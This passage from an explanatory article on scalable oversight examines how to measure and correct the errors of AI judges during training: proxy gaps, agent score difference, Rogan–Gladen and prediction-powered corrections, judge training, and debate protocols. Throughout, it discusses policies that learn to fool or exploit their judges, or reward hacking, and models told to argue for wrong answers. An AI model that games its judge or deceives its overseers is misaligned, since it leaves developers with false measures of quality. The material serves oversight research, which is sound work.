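Wang's experiment with small models on school maths gives the figures needed to apply the split to real training. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 57% of the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's test answers before training and 91% after 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy therefore grew from 24 to 66 percentage points, so more than a third of the final gap existed before training. Of the 42-point increase, 34 points came from higher acceptance and 8 from lower accuracy.

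The larger judge, with 7 billion parameters, shows why the starting gap matters. Over 150 steps of training the same policy against it, its acceptance rate rose from 47% to 58% while accuracy stayed at 33%, so the gap grew from 0.14 to 0.25. The smaller judge had about that gap before training began. A gap of 0.25 alone therefore doesn't show whether a policy has learned to exploit the judge.

Part of the starting gap comes from Wang's acceptance threshold, which 80% of right answers passed before training. For this pairing, so did 26.5% of wrong answers. If the judge had treated the test answers the same way, it would have accepted

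$$0.80 \times 0.33 + 0.265 \times 0.67 = 0.44$$

of them, for a gap of 0.11. The policy gave twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so even a modest false acceptance rate outweighed the right answers that the judge rejected. A stricter threshold could have brought acceptance down to 33% and the gap to zero, using the same judge and the same answers, but it would have rejected more of the right ones.

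The other 0.13 comes from a difference between two sets of answers. Wang set the threshold using answers the policy sampled at random according to its probabilities, but measured acceptance on answers in which it always chose the most probable token. The judge accepted 57% of the second set. Even if it accepted every right answer in that set, it must have accepted at least 36% of the wrong ones, well above 26.5%. The second set may contain fewer obvious slips, which would make its wrong answers harder to recognise.

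The threshold also limits how much the gap can grow. If a judge accepts 57% of answers at the start, its acceptance rate can rise by at most 43 points, while a judge that starts at 33% has room for a rise of up to 67. Averaging the judge's calibrated scores instead of counting acceptances would have given a different gap, probably a smaller one before training. The average score is also what training increased.

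### When experimenters decide how often the AI is wrong

A judge's measured error depends on how many of the answers it sees are wrong. In the story experiment by Michael and colleagues, human judges accepted 40% of the wrong options that a human consultant defended and rejected about 12% of the right ones. The table shows what happens if those two rates stay the same while the consultant's accuracy changes.

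| Consultant is right | Judges' verdicts that are wrong | Judges' bias (points) | Wrong verdicts if judges believed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (assigned) | 26% | +14 | 50% |
| 75% | 19% | +1 | 25% |
| 90% | 15% | −7 | 10% |

When the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, the judges look too trusting and consultancy looks unreliable. When the consultant is right 90% of the time, the same judges look slightly too suspicious and would be more accurate if they accepted every answer. These figures assume that judges accept a wrong answer equally often in each row. If genuine mistakes are harder to recognise than assigned ones, the bias in the lower rows would be more positive.

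Having the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time gives consultancy the same 50% baseline as debate, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. But Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that if debate beats this kind of consultancy, the result shows little beyond the advantage of hearing both sides over hearing only the wrong side half the time.

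They don't think letting the consultant choose its answer solves the problem, because the result then depends on how truthful current models are. They illustrate this with a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In a check on school maths questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge using OpenTrust would be more than 90% accurate without providing any oversight.

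### The reward for telling the truth

Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much more an AI gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing against it. They run a protocol twice on each question, telling the AI to argue for the right answer in one run and for the wrong answer in the other. The AI's score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the answer the AI defended. If that probability is *p*⊤ for the right answer and *p*⊥ for the wrong one, the agent score difference (ASD) is

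$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot$$

A positive ASD means that an AI scores higher by telling the truth than by lying. In the paper's example, a judge gives an honest AI's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying AI's answer a probability of 0.6, so the ASD is 0.29 (using natural logarithms). The probabilities add up to more than 1 because the judge read a different argument in each run.

This judge would side with the AI in both runs. Its accuracy would be 50% if experimenters assigned the answers evenly, and 90% if the AI chose the right answer 90% of the time. The ASD is 0.29 either way, because it does not depend on how often the AI lies. For OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is zero, as it should be for a protocol that rewards lies as much as the truth.

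When two identical models debate and speak at the same time, the two runs produce the same transcript. The probability of the wrong answer is then 1 − *p*⊤, and the ASD equals the judge's log-odds on the right answer. Judge accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure for this kind of debate, but not for comparing it with consultancy.

To avoid infinite values when a judge gives an answer a probability of zero, Sudhir and colleagues recommend squared errors instead of logarithms in practice:

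$$\text{ASD} = -\left[(p_\top-1)^2 + p_\bot^2\right] + \left[p_\top^2 + (p_\bot-1)^2\right] = 2\,(p_\top - p_\bot)$$

For a yes/no judge, this is twice Youden's J, which is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In training, J determines how strongly the average reward favours right answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate also beat consultancy on J in all five pairs where it had raised macro-F1.

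Sudhir and colleagues ran a small test, with 100 school maths questions and GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. Some of the AIs had a calculator, which the judge lacked. Debate had the highest ASD, while consultancy scored below a baseline in which the judge decided without hearing from the AI.

The main weakness of the ASD is that the lies come from models instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes models can imitate misaligned behaviour reasonably well. But even a good imitation produces typical lies, whereas a policy trained on the judge's estimates will come to produce whichever wrong answers the judge rates highest. A protocol could therefore have a high average ASD before training and still contain a weakness that a policy can learn to exploit.

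### What each measure misses

The next table applies these measures to the three invented judges. The ASD rows use the shares of right and wrong answers that each judge accepts as that judge's probabilities. The fooled fraction is the rise in the false acceptance rate divided by the largest possible rise.

| Measure | Before training | Lenient judge | Harsh judge | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
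| Proxy gap | 0 | +0.375 | −0.405 | Errors in opposite directions |
| Estimate up, true score down | – | Yes | No | Hacking while quality holds steady or improves |
| MCC | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.35 | Whether the judge or the mix of answers changed |
| Fooled fraction | 0 | 0.71 | −0.36 | Right answers that the judge rejects |
| Judge accuracy | 76% | 57.5% | 56.5% | Agreement by default when most answers are right |
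| ASD, logarithms | 0.98 | 0.17 | 2.08 | Weaknesses that only training finds |
| ASD, squared errors | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Weaknesses that only training finds |

A rising estimate alongside a falling true score is the most convincing sign of hacking, but it often doesn't appear. Wahi points out that a policy may exploit a judge's weakness from the start, or do so without getting worse at the task. Wahi describes a production system in which revising a model's instructions raised the share of its explanations that passed a judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions made the model adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at identifying defects stayed the same. Most of the apparent progress was false, even though no training took place and the true score did not fall.

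The MCC counts errors in both directions but also depends on the share of right answers. If the policy in the table improved from 60% to 90% right while the judge kept its original error rates, the MCC would fall from 0.50 to 0.35, the same value as for the harsh judge, which rejects most right answers. Youden's J would stay at 0.50 because it depends only on the two error rates.

The fooled fraction was designed for judges that accept too much. For the harsh judge it is negative, which makes the judge look better than before training. The lenient judge scores slightly higher than the harsh one on judge accuracy, although the harsh judge tells right answers from wrong ones better by every measure in the table that compares the two kinds of answer.

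The harsh judge now accepts right answers eight times as often as wrong ones, up from 2.7 times before training, so the logarithmic version of the ASD more than doubles. But the difference between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 50 to 35 percentage points, so the squared version falls. The logarithmic version is therefore a poor guide to how strong a reward training will provide. Both versions are positive for all three judges, including the lenient one, whose policy has got worse. These values are averages over all questions, so training can still favour wrong answers on some of them.

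No single number can separate damage to the judge from a change in the policy. For yes/no verdicts, at least six are needed: the share of right answers and the judge's two error rates, each measured before and after training. Every measure in the table can be calculated from these six numbers except the ASD, which can only be approximated.

### Errors in the true score

All of these calculations assume that the true score is correct, but answer keys contain mistakes. *When does debate help a weak judge?* abandoned three datasets, BigCodeBench, APPS and Omni-MATH, because too many of the labels were wrong.

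Even a small, constant rate of faulty labels can look like reward hacking. Suppose a judge never errs, but the answer key marks 5% of right answers as wrong. The table shows what an experimenter would measure as the policy improves.

| Truly right answers | Right according to the key | Apparent false acceptance rate | Apparent proxy gap | Apparent MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 7% | +0.030 | 0.94 |
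| 90% | 85.5% | 31% | +0.045 | 0.81 |

The apparent false acceptance rate more than quadruples because the policy now gives so few wrong answers that mislabelled right answers make up almost a third of the answers marked wrong in the answer key. The fooled fraction reaches 0.26 and the MCC falls, even though the judge is perfect and the policy has improved. The proxy gap hardly moves because its denominator includes all answers, not just the wrong ones.

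Wang's review of accepted answers that the key had marked wrong suggests that this happens in practice. Among 20 such answers from the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge, the software had misread four correct answers, and three others followed a plain reading of the problem that differed from the key's. About a third of the judge's apparent mistakes were therefore doubtful. Neither problem appeared in the 40 answers accepted by the 1.5-billion-parameter judge. When a judge makes fewer real mistakes, the key accounts for a larger share of its apparent mistakes.

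Software that reads the final answer can cause much larger errors when training changes the format. Wang first planned to count an answer as right only if the number followed a particular marker, but some policies stopped writing the marker during training. In two of the four runs with the smaller policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy at step 150 was 1% and 6% under this strict rule. Accuracy had not fallen under a more lenient rule, which used the last number if the marker was missing. An experimenter using the strict rule would have reported that quality collapsed while acceptance rose, which is the pattern people look for as a sign of hacking.

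A key that checks only final answers cannot detect faulty reasoning behind a right answer, and this affects the measured error in two ways. If the judge overlooks the fault and accepts the answer, the key counts the verdict as correct, so the measured error misses the judge's carelessness. If the judge notices the fault and rejects the answer, the key counts a false rejection. Suppose that 10 of the 42 right answers rejected by the harsh judge rested on invalid reasoning. By a standard that requires valid reasoning, only 60% of the answers would be right, and the gap would shrink from −0.405 to −0.305. The appropriate standard depends on the purpose of the training. Under the final-answer rule of Kenton and colleagues, these rejections would still be errors.

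### When diverging curves are evidence of hacking

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, which checked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to a separate set of medical and scientific questions.

In the main medical run, the training judge's and gold judge's scores first rose together. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. At step 600, the training judge accepted 41.5% of all criteria when the gold judge rejected them, and rejected only 2.5% when the gold judge accepted them, so their disagreements did not cancel out. In the science run, the gold score fell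 by 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues call the gold judge their best available estimate of quality but "not ground truth", so they do not interpret the size of the gap between the two curves. Instead, they rely on the curves moving in opposite directions. They argue that a fixed bias would shift a judge's whole curve up or down by a constant, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises.

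The argument is valid for a constant bias. If the gold score is always quality plus some fixed amount, it can fall only when quality falls. It also holds under a weaker condition that is more realistic for yes/no verdicts. If a judge has fixed error rates, its average score is

$$S = \text{FAR} + (1 - \text{FAR} - \text{FRR})\,Q$$

where *Q* is the share of criteria that the answers truly meet, and FAR and FRR are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. The bias is not constant here, because it depends on *Q*. But as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the factor in front of *Q* is positive and the score moves in the same direction as quality. Two judges with fixed error rates would therefore always rise and fall together.

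The gap between the training judge's score and the gold judge's score can widen without any reward hacking. Suppose the gold judge is perfect, while the training judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. If the share of correct answers falls from 50% to 40% for a reason unrelated to hacking, the training judge's score falls from 55% to 50%, and the gap doubles from 5 to 10 points. A widening gap is therefore weaker evidence of hacking than scores that move in opposite directions.

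If the training judge's score and the gold judge's score move in opposite directions, at least one judge's error rates must have changed, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which judge's. Error rates can change even if both judge models are frozen, because they depend on the kind of answer being judged. Suppose the gold judge accepts 90% of right answers written in full sentences but only 50% of those written as terse lists, and rejects all wrong answers. The training judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones in either format. During training, the policy switches from full sentences to lists, and the share of its answers that are right rises from 50% to 60%. The training judge's score rises from 57.5% to 65%, while the gold score falls from 45% to 30%. This looks as if the policy has learned to hack the training judge, even though its answers have improved.

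Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their claims would hold if the bias were constant but not if it depended on the answers, so they also examined the answers themselves. Late in training, the policy relied on templates with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science questions reached the length limit. Such text can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" while containing little information, so a real decline in quality is the more likely explanation. But the format changed so much that the gold judge's error rates may well have changed too, which makes the size of the decline uncertain. Nearly all the configurations had only one training run.

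Hacking can also occur when the curves rise together, as it did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the policy fooled both judges. The gold judge's bias grew as the policy moved towards answers that exploited it, so a fixed bias cannot explain that result.

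## How overseers' estimates can be corrected

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests that experimenters have with judges. A test misses some people who have a disease and flags some who don't, so the share of positive results differs from the share of people who are ill. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula that works back from the share of positive results to the true share, using the test's two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. For a judge's verdicts, the formula is

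$$\text{share right} = \frac{\text{acceptance rate} - \text{FAR}}{1 - \text{FRR} - \text{FAR}}$$

where FAR and FRR are the false acceptance and false rejection rates, as before, and the denominator is Youden's J.

The invented judge begins with a false rejection rate of 20% and a false acceptance rate of 30%. Before training, it accepts 60% of answers, and the formula correctly gives 60% as the share that are right. A developer might keep using these error rates after training. If the judge has become lenient and accepts 87.5% of answers, the formula gives 115%. If it has become harsh and accepts 29.5%, the formula gives −1%, although 70% of the answers are right.

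Impossible results like these are useful warnings. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that they occur when the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share. With the old error rates, the judge would accept 30% of answers from a policy that was always wrong and 80% from one that was always right, so an acceptance rate outside that range shows that the error rates have changed. But the error rates can also change while the acceptance rate stays within the range. If the false acceptance rate rises to 60% and the false rejection rate falls to 5% while half of the answers are right, the judge accepts 77.5% and the formula gives a believable but wrong estimate that 95% are right.

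With the lenient judge's new error rates, the formula gives the correct 50%. But measuring those rates requires answers from the current policy whose true scores are known, and the formula uses these answers inefficiently. Suppose a developer checks 100 right and 100 wrong answers and also collects 1,000 verdicts from the lenient judge. By the variance formula in Edwards and colleagues' paper, the result has a 95% margin of error of about ±33 percentage points. Checking 200 random answers and ignoring the judge would give a margin of ±7 points. The formula's margin is wider because it divides every sampling error by J, which has fallen to 0.15.

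The Rogan–Gladen correction therefore saves work only when error rates carry over from answers that someone has already checked, and this is often an assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether points from two reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers measured its error rates on 164 pairs and applied them to 65,704. None of the 164 pairs compared two human reviewers, and the paper calls applying the error rates to such pairs "a plausible but untested assumption".

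Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a judge's error rates differ between the models it marks. Two judges marked answers by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. In the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma 3 was 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. A developer who measures error rates before training and applies them to the trained policy is also transferring them from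 one model to another.

### A fresh labelled sample

Another method does without error rates. In prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, the judge rates a large number of answers, and someone finds the true scores of a small random sample. The corrected average is

$$\text{average estimate on all answers} - \text{average of (estimate} - \text{true score) in the sample}$$

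The lenient judge's estimates average 87.5%. In the labelled sample, the judge overrates answers by an average of 37.5 points, within sampling error, and subtracting this gives a corrected figure of 50%. The method requires no assumptions about how the judge errs, and it also works for ratings and probabilities.

The correction assumes that the labelled sample comes from the same distribution as the other answers. The invented judge's errors cancelled before training, so a labelled sample drawn then would show an average error of zero and leave the lenient judge's 87.5% and the harsh judge's 29.5% uncorrected. In a real example, the 3-billion-parameter judge overrated Wang's smaller policy by 24 points before training and accepted 91% of its answers afterwards. Subtracting the old error would give 67%, but the policy's accuracy was 25%. Best-of-*n* causes the same problem without training,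 so the labelled sample has to come from the selected answers.

A developer tracking a training run needs new labels at every checkpoint. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends testing, for each policy, whether the judge's calibrated scores are still right on average. If they aren't, the developer should recalibrate the judge or stop reporting absolute levels of quality. Passing this test does not rule out errors at the top of the score range, which matter most when the highest-scoring answer is selected.

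The labels are also less useful when the judge is poor, and the simple version of prediction-powered inference can then be less precise than using the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the judge's estimates by how informative they are. The table shows the 95% margins for the three invented judges with 200 labels from the current policy and unlimited verdicts.

| | Truly right | Accepted | Rogan–Gladen, old error rates | Labels alone | Simple version | Weighted version |
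|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 60% | 60% | ±6.8 | ±6.8 | ±5.9 |
| Lenient judge | 50% | 87.5% | 115% | ±6.9 | ±7.4 | ±6.7 |
| Harsh judge | 70% | 29.5% | −1% | ±6.4 | ±7.2 | ±5.9 |

With the best weight, the judge's verdicts reduce the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the judge's MCC. Before training, the MCC is 0.50, and the verdicts make 200 labels as informative as 267. For the lenient judge, whose MCC is 0.23, they make 200 labels only as informative as 211, so the verdicts add little once a policy has learned to fool its judge.

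Even the weighted version can mislead when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 did not contain the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large.

Like shrinkage, both statistical methods correct the average but don't change the ranking of answers. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) proves that no strictly increasing rescaling of a judge's scores can change its AUC. A developer can use these methods to detect that training has gone wrong, but not to repair the reward. Improving the ranking requires correcting some kinds of answer differently from others, for example by lowering the scores of fluent answers more than those of clumsy ones. A judge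 can learn to make such corrections from examples.

### Training the judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael tried to remove a judge's bias before training other models against it. The judge answered questions about stories it could not read. Unmodified GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in its stated probabilities and sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half of the time. Fine-tuning it on human judgments collected by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues made it more accurate and better calibrated on transcripts it had not trained on.

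They then froze the judge and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to persuade it, either as a debater or as a consultant. The judge's calibration did not carry over to the new consultant. Before the consultant's training, the judge sided with it only 36% of the time, so the bias had gone from +22 percentage points to −14. After the training, the judge sided with it 50% of the time, which brought the average bias to zero, but the judge was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than before the consultant trained.

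Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The debaters learned to quote 96% more of the story, while the consultants seemed to quote less. Debaters that won more often with this judge also tended to win more often with an unmodified GPT-4o judge, and the correlation between the two judges' win rates was 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what appealed to the first judge in particular.

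Arnesen and colleagues also tried a correction that needs no labels. They had one consultant argue for each of the two possible answers, in separate conversations, and combined the judge's two estimates. If the judge overrates every consultant equally, the error cancels. Accuracy rose from 68% with one consultant to 72%. Showing the judge both arguments together gave 75%, and debate gave 77%. Such comparisons improve the ranking of two rival answers but, like debate between rival answers, rely on exactly one of them being right.

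The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an earlier experiment that kept training the judge while the debaters trained. Two copies of a Claude 2 model each wrote one argument about a hidden story, without seeing the other's. The debaters were rewarded based on the judge's preference between their answers, and the judge was trained on the answer key. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, averaged over debaters of various strengths. A second judge, trained on the same questions but shown no arguments, stayed near 67%, so the first had become better at using the arguments and had not just learned to guess such answers. The first judge's accuracy also suffered less when one debater was stronger than the other. Stronger pairs of debaters did not clearly make it more accurate.

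Developers can also train a judge specifically to avoid its most common mistake. *OSReward* (2026) trained judges to decide whether an AI had completed a task on a computer. Judges of these tasks most often err by accepting failed attempts. After ordinary fine-tuning, a second stage trained the judge on about 3,100 records, mostly of failed attempts that it sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected. This made its errors more balanced. Like other ways of training a judge, this method can improve both the average and the ranking, but it needs many examples with known outcomes.

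### Why the evidence must come from the protocol

A judge should give the same evidence less weight when an advocate has chosen it. Suppose a random passage from a story looks convincing for a right answer 30% of the time and for a wrong one 3% of the time. If right and wrong answers are equally likely, a convincing random passage makes the answer 91% likely to be right (30/33). A consultant who can search 30 random passages will almost always find a convincing one for a right answer, but will also find one for 60% of wrong answers. The same passage, when the consultant has chosen it, makes the answer only about 63% likely to be right (1/1.6).

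A judge trained on random passages would report 91% confidence in an answer supported by a convincing passage, which is far too confident when a consultant chose the passage. It would also be too confident in answers without a convincing passage. Such an answer has a 42% chance of being right if the passage was random, but almost none if a consultant searched 30 passages and found nothing better. If the consultant can search 100 passages, it finds a convincing one for 95% of wrong answers, so a convincing passage justifies only 51% confidence. The judge therefore has to keep training on evidence chosen by the current players.

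The 2026 image experiment tested this with its small neural-network judge, whose input is four cells of an image. At each step, the players searched for their best moves against the current judge, and the judge was then trained to predict the image's true class from the cells they had chosen. In one version, the judge's input also included the class that the first player or consultant had named.

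In that version, the consultant named the right class for 94.4% of the handwritten digits and 75.5% of the whitened clothing images. The figures had been 90.4% and 50.6% against the frozen judge under the strictest selection. Part of the improvement may come from a weaker search, because the consultant now considered 1,296 sets of cells per image instead of all 58,905.

With the same search budget, debates in which each player revealed two cells at once scored 93.4% to 94.1% on digits and 75.4% to 76.2% on clothing. Debates in which players alternated single cells scored 5 to 10 points lower, and the researchers have no clear explanation for the gap. Consultancy therefore did about as well as the best form of debate or better, and the critic's large advantage against the frozen judge had disappeared.

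The trained judge almost always adopted the class that the consultant named. This worked because the judge still penalised false claims that the cells contradicted, so telling the truth was usually the consultant's best choice. As in Roger's open consultancy, a judge that mostly agrees with an AI can still give it an incentive to answer correctly.

What the judge is trained to predict also matters. In a version the researchers abandoned, the judge was trained to predict only whether the named class was correct. In 10 of 13 setups, the players' accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes, while the judge's training error kept falling. This is probably because once the players mostly name wrong classes, a judge that rejects every answer is almost always right. Its estimates are then accurate on average, but they give the players no reason to name the right class.

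None of this shows that people would improve in the same way. The image judge had no prior opinions and received the true label after each of many thousands of games. People have prior beliefs, get tired, and can study only a limited number of debates. The researchers acknowledge that real oversight ultimately rests on human judgment, which developers can train only to a limited extent.

The more basic problem is that debate is meant for questions without an answer key, and training a judge requires one. All three debate experiments tested the judge on the same kind of task it had trained on. As a more relevant test, the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* proposes training the judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training debaters on a new kind of task whose answers only the experimenters know. Success would suggest that a judge can learn to assess arguments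 in general. But the frozen judge would again face debaters who are free to search for its weaknesses.

### Protocols that tolerate mistaken judgments

Word limits on critics make the judge's errors harder to exploit without correcting them. Some theoretical protocols aim to guarantee that such errors are hard to exploit. They address the obfuscated arguments problem, a weakness of the original debate proposal. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of them false, so that neither debater can find a false one. The honest debater knows there is a flaw but can't point to it, and so loses.

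*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which a prover splits its claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge it. If neither side can tell where a mistake is, the estimator can assign low probabilities without locating it, and the prover cannot show that any particular one is unreasonable. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average using computation comparable to the prover's.

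An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose an argument depends on 100 steps, each with a 99% probability of being correct. The probability that all 100 are correct could be anywhere from 0 to 99%, depending on how the errors are related, so small errors in the estimates can overturn the conclusion. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct. In the software example of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a programmer would have to supply enough tests that doubt about any one of them doesn't undermine the case for the code.

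Stability is needed only for correct answers to be accepted. Wrong answers lose on average even without it, so the protocol allows more false rejections to limit false acceptances. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims or picks one subclaim to examine further.

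In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it. If the first debater says that two thirds do but the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be misreported. The second debater can then pick one of the papers counted as support at random and have at least a 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4 chance of finding a misreported one. If the first debater says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one misreported paper could change the result, so the chance of finding it could be as low as 1 in 50. In that case, the second debater may win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to small errors.

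If a dispute passes through three such levels, each run has at least a 1/64 chance of finding a false statement. Over 200 runs, the chance of finding one is about 96%, whereas checking every branch with 99 subclaims per level would take about 970,000 checks. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, not just on average. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover–estimator debate the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's.

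These protocols work without an answer key, but they require claims that break down into stable arguments and a person to judge the last subclaim. They are designed to make right answers score higher than wrong ones, so they address the ranking but can leave the average too low. They also treat the person's judgment as the standard of truth. A stable argument can withstand a few scattered mistakes, but if the judge consistently believes one kind of false paper and such papers make up more than a sixth of the literature, the first debater can win with a false claim. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can find false statements with substantially fewer queries, so further progress requires assumptions about how people judge.

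Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with prover–estimator debate. Both players were copies of a Llama model, first with 1 billion parameters and later with 3 and 8 billion, and they debated questions about stories. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the person who judges the final subclaim. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and used reinforcement learning to train the prover.

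Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The small estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities did not become reliably better calibrated. In a published transcript from the 3-billion-parameter run, its probabilities stayed near 50% at every level, even though it could read the story. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. Its average reward stayed near or below zero, and the rewards were only weakly related to correctness.

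Guan and Hou conclude that models can't learn the behaviour the protocol's incentives favour through this kind of training, and they regard the failure as structural, not a matter of scale. The results don't establish that, because the smallest prover hardly changed during training and so never became the skilled opponent that the theorems assume. The debates were also shallow, and the researchers did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment does show how much the guarantees assume. An estimator has to produce sensible probabilities for claims in ordinary language, and a prover has to write relevant subclaims, before either can learn anything from the protocol's rewards.
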